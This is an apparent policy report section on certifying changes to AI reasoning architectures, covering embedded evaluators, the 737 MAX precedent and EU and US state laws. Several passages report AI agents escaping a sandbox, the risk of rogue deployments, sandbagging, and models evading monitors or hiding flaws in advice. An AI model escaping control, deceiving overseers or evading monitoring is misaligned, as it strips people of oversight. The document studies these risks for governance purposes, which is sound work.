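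McCann proves two main results in a proof assistant, which checks every step of the argument. The first is that no program can carry out an unauthorised action through the layer, whatever it computes internally. The second is that if the layer permits every action in a run, the program produces the same result as it would have without the layer. In this model, controlling actions doesn't reduce what a system can compute, so a developer could in principle add loops without loosening the restrictions.

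For the customer list, this is better than any test of the assistant's reasoning. But the layer checks what kind of action the program requests and whether it has permission, not whether the action is wise. McCann shows that two programs can start with the same kind of request even though one finishes and the other runs forever. Similarly, a correct repair to the discount code and a harmful change to it are both permitted edits to the same file, so the shop still needs to check the edit itself.

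The proofs also assume that the real software implements the layer correctly and that every action passes through it. McCann, who works for a company that develops such software, tested an interpreter against its specification with more than 70,000 random sequences and found no mismatches. But in July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that stored software packages, and OpenAI concluded that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

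Restricting what a system can do is still a good reason to require less evidence about its reasoning. An assistant that can edit only the discount code, in a shop that recalculates every charge, doesn't need the same review as one that can reach the payment system. Restrictions help much less when the system's output is advice. If the programmer asks the looped assistant to redesign the payment system and then builds it herself, the design could contain a flaw that the assistant chose not to mention, even though the assistant never performed a forbidden action.

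## Developers and outside evaluators as certifiers

The vendor's gate calls for an outside evaluator to plant faults, but somebody also has to judge the safety case, approve the move, and reverse it if the assistant misbehaves. People use "certifying" for four separate jobs: producing the evidence, checking it, deciding whether it is good enough, and withdrawing permission later.

For the coding assistant, the vendor would write the safety case and run the test repairs. A checker would rerun a sample of the repairs, plant new faults and read the assistant's reasoning. Someone with authority would then approve or refuse the move. Someone monitoring the live shops would need the power to restore the old assistant at any hour. If the vendor did all four jobs, its customers would be relying on evidence that nobody else had examined.

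Konrad and colleagues accept many kinds of reviewer, including regulators, accredited auditors, standards bodies and public-interest organisations. They want a named institution to remain responsible for the decision, whoever does the review. For each candidate, it therefore helps to ask which of the jobs it can do, what it can see, who pays it, and whether it can say no.

### Safety bodies inside developers

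Developers currently do all four jobs for their own models. In the usual if-then procedure described by the Frontier Model Forum, the developer itself judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Outsiders may help confirm that the developer's tests work.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 left decisions with the company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. OpenAI said the document publicly explains how existing practices meet new legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, a title taken from its main safety policy. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

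Insiders can see every prototype and stop a training run within minutes. They also sometimes withhold approval, as OpenAI's leaders did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company's leaders usually own a good deal of its stock, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to go public. A board has more distance from the work, but it depends on management for most of what it knows.

The conflict of interest can affect the evidence as well as the decision. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, which would have required a slowdown if a model crossed certain thresholds. He later said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted in the newsletter Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure,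 and the company has since dropped the binding commitments. His account suggests that the more a developer stands to lose from a finding, the less anyone should rely on the developer alone to make it, so strict gates need outside checking more than lenient ones do.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to its models and records, but belongs to another organisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies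 to slow model development*, Altman called the idea great and said "we will do the same".

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. But on October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

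Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms for METR that were much closer to the promise. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that only METR has this top tier of access. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

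For a gate on reasoning regimes, the most important detail of METR's access to Anthropic's models is whether it includes their architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, model architecture remains off limits to METR. An earlier story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists "certain model architecture details" only among the things Anthropic may redact. If METR can see the design but can't publish it, METR could still confirm that a new model has no more loops than the old one. Otherwise, it would have to infer this from the model's behaviour or take Anthropic's word for it.

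Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He expects six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is a fair objection to having METR certify everything Anthropic does, but six people could probably review one change of regime properly.

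### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Their terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
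| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research's agreement is the most relevant to monitorability. Apollo will assess four claims, including that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, and it may examine training data, intermediate versions of models, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to.

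Under one sensible rule, Apollo Research can publish what those employees reveal in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can still keep the information private, but readers will know that something is missing.

Critics don't think these terms fulfil Altman's pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion takes place. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first task in Amodei's description of the job. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case,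 though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability with Korbak, worked at OpenAI while outside auditors were bargaining over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the company was negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

The critics are right about the pledge. The agreements may still produce useful evidence, but they give the assessors only one of the four jobs, and no assessor can delay a training run or a release. Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a further study in early 2027 of how test results inform release decisions, which would at least let an outsider look at how OpenAI decides.

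### What outside reviews have produced

Several earlier reviews show that outsiders can learn a lot, though little of it may reach the public. The broadest is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test its monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. From August to October, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, in a project separate from its embedded team. The UK's AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

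| Review | What evaluators examined | What became public | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | Their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, and information about internal use and monitoring | A joint report on the whole group | A report to each company, and details the companies removed |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Internal code and documents, and interviews with some technical staff | A broad summary | A 61-page report, and any redactions OpenAI made to the summary |
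| METR at Anthropic | Scores of unreleased models, other internal data, and staff interviews | METR's conclusions and some evidence | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| AISI at OpenAI | Prototypes, versions with some protections removed, and monitoring models with access to chains of thought | OpenAI's summary of more than a dozen vulnerability reports | The full reports |

In its pilot, METR examined whether AI agents used inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. Because METR assessed companies rather than products, it could cover models that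 no customer had seen.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they had plenty of influence over it. Any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know, by design, whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. Participants could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement. These admissions are to its credit, and they show that an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it needs access to the companies'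 models and uses free computing credits from them.

The Anthropic study shows both the strength and the weakness of such arrangements. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR published these findings weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. But Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from the roughly 100-page report, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would help others go faster and make the risks worse.

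British taxpayers fund AISI, so it depends less on good relations with developers, but it also works by agreement with them. Its awkward finding about Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks did become public. In the 2025 work, AISI and OpenAI met weekly, and OpenAI fixed weaknesses as AISI reported them. This is a good way to improve safeguards, but it makes the tester partly a collaborator, and a certifier who has spent months helping to repair a system may find it hard to fail that system.

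Outside reviewers also have limited time. METR and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Still, outside reviewers can help find problems that insiders have missed. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make chains of thought harder to monitor.

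### What a certifier has to see

A reviewer can judge the coding assistant's price repairs without knowing how the model works, but needs to know more to certify that a change of reasoning regime hasn't made the model too hard to monitor.

An outside evaluator first needs the model's architecture, or at least a reliable account of it. Staff interviews, which Redwood Research would accept instead, may not be enough, because an employee may not know about a detail such as the reuse of cache slots in a looped model. A better compromise would be for the evaluator to run an agreed depth calculation on the developer's code, in the developer's offices, and publish only the ratio of the model's depth to that of a public model. Rivals would learn that the new model was, say, three times as deep, but not how its designers had achieved this.

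The evaluator also needs the raw reasoning, because a summary may leave out the incriminating part. Davies and Bearman note that without the raw reasoning, nobody outside can reproduce a developer's scores for legibility, faithfulness or detection. Apollo Research (2026) adds that under voluntary arrangements, reading the chain of thought is a primary way to check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. It expects more capable models to get better at hiding this, so evaluators will need to examine models more deeply. For a looped model that writes little, they would need access to its internal numbers and to earlier versions from the same training run.

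The evaluator should also see prototypes, while the company can still easily abandon an unreadable design. Redwood Research also proposes that companies disclose roughly how much of their research computing and how many of their researchers they devote to such designs.

Finally, the evaluator has to be able to run new experiments. In the stress tests Redwood Research proposes, a model tries to complete a secret harmful task without alerting a monitor. Testers first ask the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to be better at evasion, in case it has been sandbagging. An evaluator who may only read the developer's results, or use the model through an ordinary customer account, can't run these tests.

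Developers have several reasons to refuse such access. Rivals could use raw reasoning to train their own models, and the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information. A model's architecture is among its developer's most valuable secrets. Companies also fear that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. The Indian Express reports that companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

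These are good reasons not to publish the material, but much weaker reasons to keep it from a few people bound by confidentiality. McCandlish's argument about giving others a road map, for example, concerns publication. The remaining risk is a leak, which companies already accept with thousands of employees. Barring evaluators from working at two companies also has a drawback, because few organisations can do this work and only someone who has seen several companies can compare them.

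### What outsiders can verify today

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines how far outsiders could govern AI systems at inference time, when a trained model is in use. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a scale from 1 (a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially) to 4 (the mechanism exists only as an academic idea). Fifteen rate a 1.

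These ratings don't show that outsiders can verify fifteen properties of a model today, because a rating of 1 means that the technology exists, not that it is reliable enough for a regulator. The ratings also hold only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. A dishonest operator could run a different model from the one it claims to run, or subvert attestation, the technical means of proving what software a machine is running. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable, state-backed operator. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model, although controls in the surrounding platform may survive.

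A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave the same rating as Ansari on five. They differed on two, including chain-of-thought monitorability, which the second person rated one step more pessimistically. Seven is a small sample, so this mainly shows that experts can reasonably disagree about how ready monitorability is.

Outsiders therefore depend mostly on the developer's cooperation to verify a reasoning regime. Suppose an evaluator certifies the coding assistant with two loops, and the vendor later serves a version with eight. The programmer would notice only that it had improved. Unless the evaluator can inspect the vendor's servers, it cannot confirm that customers are still using the version it certified.

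### What happened with the 737 MAX

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. According to the technology site The Decoder, he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency able to block dangerous models, and offered the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, these employees represented the regulator while working for Boeing. The US transport department's inspector general found that the share of certification plans delegated to Boeing rose from about a third early in the project to almost nine in ten.

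One new feature was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed conditions, then extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail surface about four times as far. According to the inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

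A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its employees who represented the FAA. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported on a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

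Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who represent it at large aircraft manufacturers, and the law forbids companies to interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical system, it must validate the assumptions about how pilots will react. These changes didn't remove the conflict of interest. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that the company could still retaliate through pay and the order in which it laid people off.

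MCAS resembles a change of reasoning regime in some important ways. It looked like a modest addition to a familiar product, its power increased after the first review, and the people who had to judge the increase didn't always know about it. A developer could similarly get approval for a few loops and later add more. A certifier must therefore hear about design changes directly, and approval should lapse when the design goes beyond what the certifier reviewed.

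Aviation and AI differ in other ways, mostly to AI's disadvantage. The FAA had legal power, detailed standards and decades of accident data, and it delegated some of its authority to Boeing. No comparable regulator oversees AI developers' safety teams, so their role is closer to self-certification than to delegated certification. An AI system can also do harm during training, whereas an airliner endangers few people before it flies. Grounding the aircraft removed the danger, but withdrawing an AI system may not.

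### Who should do which job

| Candidate | Jobs it can do now | What it sees | Who pays | Can it refuse a move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff and leadership | All four | Almost everything | The developer | Yes, if leadership agrees |
| Developer's board | Deciding and withdrawing | Mostly what management reports | The developer | Yes |
| Embedded evaluator | Checking | What its agreement allows | Varies; METR takes no fee | No |
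| AISI | Checking | What the developer agrees to share | The UK government | No |

Certification by developers is fast, and nobody else understands a new architecture as well in its first months. An outside checker who misunderstands it could approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one. This is a strong reason to have developers produce the evidence and to let them stop their own systems at any time. But it does little to justify letting them approve their own moves to more powerful reasoning, because the same knowledge would let them present the evidence selectively.

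Independent evaluators bring new tests and risk their reputation if they approve a bad model. But the developer chooses them, so if it dislikes a report it can choose someone else next time, and an evaluator that loses access to frontier models can't do its work. More money from the developer wouldn't solve this. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could choose the evaluator for each review.

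Only a public authority can compel a developer to cooperate and refuse permission without the developer's consent. But the 737 MAX shows that legal power isn't enough if the regulator lacks the staff to understand the product or the will to resist its maker. A public certifier for AI would have to compete for experts with companies that pay far more. It might also approve changes slowly, or give in to political pressure to approve them quickly.

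Dividing the jobs uses each candidate's strengths. The developer should produce the evidence, and an evaluator it didn't choose should check it. A public authority should decide on moves that could cause serious harm outside the company. The vendor could still decide on smaller moves, such as letting the web-shop assistant repair prices overnight, provided the evaluator's findings are public. Any of the three should be able to suspend permission, but only whoever granted it should be able to restore it. Suspending a safe system by mistake usually wastes money and time, but waiting for everyone to agree before suspending an unsafe one could be much worse.

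The main objection is that several organisations may each assume that another has checked properly, as parts of the FAA and Boeing seem to have done. One remedy is to record which questions each party examined and who is responsible for the final decision. Konrad and colleagues also recommend that evaluators report their disagreements instead of averaging them, so that a favourable overall score doesn't obscure a single warning about hidden reasoning.

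No public authority currently decides whether an AI system may move to more powerful reasoning, so developers decide. The most useful step they could take without new laws is to let an outside evaluator publish a verdict before the move, with every redaction marked. OpenAI could still have released a model like Astra under this rule, but any objection from the evaluator would already have been public, with the evaluator named.

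## What laws require and who can stop a move

Only a law can require a developer to wait, though an evaluator can embarrass one by publishing an objection. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted rules for the most powerful AI models. None of these laws explicitly makes a change of reasoning regime a trigger, so whether such a change creates a duty depends on how each law defines the models and changes it covers.

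### Why counting training isn't enough

Legislators wanted to identify the most powerful models before anyone had tested them, so they set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The three states' laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, where it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk."

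A developer can estimate this number in advance, and it has been a rough guide to capability. It determines which models a law covers, but not what happens to a covered model later. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and now uses another 3 × 10²⁴ to teach it to loop its middle layers. California and Illinois add later training to the original total, which rises by 1% to 3.03 × 10²⁶. The laws already covered the model, and the increase crosses no new threshold. A model that started at 9 × 10²⁵ would stay outside the state laws after the same 1% increase, regardless of how it reasoned.

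Computation at inference doesn't count, even if the looped model does twice as much arithmetic for every word it writes. When researchers ran the Ouro models at eight loops instead of four, they did no further training, so the change would have added nothing to the total. A higher effort setting or a new set of tools would also add nothing.

The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The criteria it may consider include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. In the US, Executive Order 14409 instead defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls a good first step. Such a benchmark would detect loops that made a model a better hacker, but not loops that only made its reasoning harder to read. Outsiders also can't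 check a classified test. Taylor, who helped set up the government's AI safety testing in 2023, wants a public set of evaluations alongside it.

### What counts as a modified model

Most of these laws also have wording about changes to an existing model or system, which is a more promising trigger.

| Rules | Which later changes count | Who decides in the first instance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any change that makes the technical documentation out of date | The provider |
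| EU code of practice for these models | A change that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks | The provider |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose | The provider |
| California, New York and Illinois | Release of a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model | The developer |

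Vietnam similarly requires conformity assessments, audits and independent tests of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

The wording is hard to apply in some cases. Suppose the developer's looped update is ready for customers in Paris, Sacramento, New York and Chicago. It scores about the same on benchmarks and its answers cost less, but it writes half as much reasoning as the previous version, and the company's monitor catches fewer problems.

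### The update in Europe

The AI Act requires the developer to keep technical documentation up to date for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The documentation must describe the model's architecture, so it has to mention the loops. But the AI Office sees it only on request.

The code of practice, which is voluntary, goes further. Meta declined to sign it, but companies that sign can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. They give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, and more computation at inference. Before a company puts a deliberate change on the market, it must finish the new risk assessment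 and update the report. Under the code, companies should also generally have independent evaluators test the model.

This is the closest thing in current law to a check on moves between reasoning regimes. Whether it applies to the looped update depends on the developer's original safety argument. If the developer argued that its model was safe because monitors could read its reasoning, halving that reasoning clearly undermines the argument. But the argument arguably still holds if it was only that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the benchmark scores haven't moved.

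OpenAI's governance framework shows how one signatory interprets the code. Its examples of what would call for an updated report are material changes in capability through further post-training, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. The examples don't include tools or inference computation, but OpenAI is still bound by the code's wording. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. The looped update would pass this periodic check on the first condition alone. The code's test for a similarly safe model suits this case better because it also covers known differences in architecture that could foreseeably increase risk.

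The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model, including its source code, which would let its experts compare the depth of the old and new versions. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce the risk. It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

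The Commission can use these powers to remove a model only once it is on the European market. It doesn't approve models before release, and it can't stop a company in California from training a looped model there.

The rules also have a gap for companies that modify other people's models. Suppose the web shop's vendor takes an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 3 × 10²³ to add the loops. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, so the threshold here is 10²⁵ operations. The vendor used 1% of the original computation, so it has no duties as a provider, and the original developer played no part in the change. Unless the vendor sells the result for a high-risk use, perhaps nobody has to assess the loops.

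### The update in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier transparency act, requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

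The act doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification is big enough to report. A developer whose criterion is a rise in capability could add the loops without reporting them.

Even a developer that reported the update wouldn't have to reveal much about the model's reasoning. The required contents include the model's supported languages, types of output and intended uses, but not its architecture or how well anyone can monitor it. OpenAI left loops out of Astra's system card, but California's list doesn't require a developer to mention them. The risk summaries might mention monitoring, but they cover only catastrophes, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A looped assistant that overcharged thousands of shoppers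 would fall well short of that threshold.

No official has to approve the report, and the developer can publish it on the day of release. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual sales.

The act is stronger in one respect, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law. If a company wrote that it would treat any doubling of opaque serial depth as a substantial modification, and would test monitorability before releasing the modified model, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. But the company could drop the promise and release the looped model the next day, because it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons.

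California also gets some information about models that aren't on sale. Frameworks must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and large developers send summaries of their assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Developers must also report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model is harder to read, its developer could catch and therefore report fewer of these incidents.

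From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. It has to consider whether developers could apply a definition before training and whether outsiders could verify it, both of which matter for an architectural trigger. The review doesn't cover the act's other terms, including the phrase that matters most for the looped update.

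New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the closest American equivalent to a power to stop a release. After negotiations with the governor, the legislature replaced that text with one modelled on California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that the final version omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts and lowers the fines, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The contents page of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists a section on rulemaking authority, so regulators may be able to ask for more detail about modifications without a new statute.

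### The update in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of California's text, including the undefined phrase "substantially modified". It mainly adds a requirement that every large frontier developer hire an independent auditor once a year, starting January 1, 2028.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read those versions on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report has to list any material deviations from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. The developer then has 30 days to publish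 a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor has to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the framework defines a substantial modification as a rise in capability, an auditor could find full compliance even though the looped update went unreported. Cooley expects audits to also verify that safeguards work. A good auditor may well do so, but the act's list of required contents doesn't clearly include it.

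The audit also comes too late to block a release. If the developer released the looped version in February and its auditor reported in December, the public might not see the redacted report until January. An annual audit is better at discovering that a company routinely misclassifies its updates than at catching a single misclassified update.

Audits can also make staff less candid. Cooley warns that a report could become a road map for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in audits. Staff who expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their doubts about a new architecture may not write them down. This gives lawmakers a reason to protect candid internal assessments, though not a good enough reason to do without audits.

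Illinois has a requirement that resembles a licence. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. Failing to file the statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses and owners, but not how the model reasons.

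### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company could skip its audit without breaking any law.

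The accord covers companies in every state and didn't need Congress to act, which has some value while Illinois's audit requirement is still more than a year away. The signatories could also give it legal weight by copying its commitments into the frameworks they publish in California. Breaking one could then cost them up to $1 million.

### Private verifiers with public approval

Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor and largely leaves them to find a suitable one. In California, two laws that the governor signed on September 9, 2026 set up official recognition for auditors but don't require any AI developer to hire one.

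SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state recognizes as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how organizations apply and what they must prove. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider applicants' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess.

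A recognised organisation may charge the developer reasonable market rates, but the payment terms may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations. These must take account of failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any other conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's integrity or competence.

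The companion law covers AI auditors more generally. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with state AI rules must first join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating with the company days after signing a favourable report.

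The best argument for such bodies is that customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to the used-car market in George Akerlof's economic model. Buyers who can't distinguish good cars from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a seller gains little by offering a good car. Publishing more doesn't solve the problem, because a developer that documents its weaknesses gives rivals and plaintiffs evidence to use against it, while a competitor that stays silent avoids that risk. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought responsible AI practices made companies more likely to succeed, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. An independent certificate could give such investors something to rely on. However, the survey is small,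 and the Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, exists to promote this kind of trust signal.

Private verifiers can also change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. An organisation could apply to California with a test that compares how well monitors read a model before and after its architecture changes, and nobody would have to redefine "substantially modified" first. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation that supported both bills, called them a "thoughtful and durable framework".

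The main argument against SB 813's verifiers is that a developer that dislikes one verifier's verdict can hire another, as it can with outside evaluators today. The ban on success fees doesn't prevent this. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could similarly take their mortgage securities to whichever credit-rating agency gave the best rating. If each of five verifiers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, a developer that tries all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. SB 813 requires verifiers to report their methods, funding and governance every year, but not the systems they refused. The state should require them to report refusals too.

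Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by AI companies, that would test models they volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor makes a related objection to this proposal, that it puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. He prefers public evaluations, with government purchasing as an incentive. Federal agencies could refuse to buy a system unless it came with evidence of which limits were checked, how, and with what uncertainty.

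A certificate may also protect the developer more than the public. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits, which would have made a lenient verifier very valuable to them. The enacted version instead makes an audit relevant in court but not decisive, and requires the state to declare publicly that its criteria don't endorse any AI system.

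With this protection gone, developers have less reason to seek certification. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. It will probably attract developers who expect to pass, and a company planning a large increase in hidden reasoning could stay away.

Connecticut's HB 5222 takes the smaller step of piloting independent verification organizations. A pilot could show how often verifiers disagree, a question California's law leaves open. If several verifiers examined the same model after an outsider had planted faults in it, the state could see which verifiers missed the faults before it let anyone rely on their certificates.

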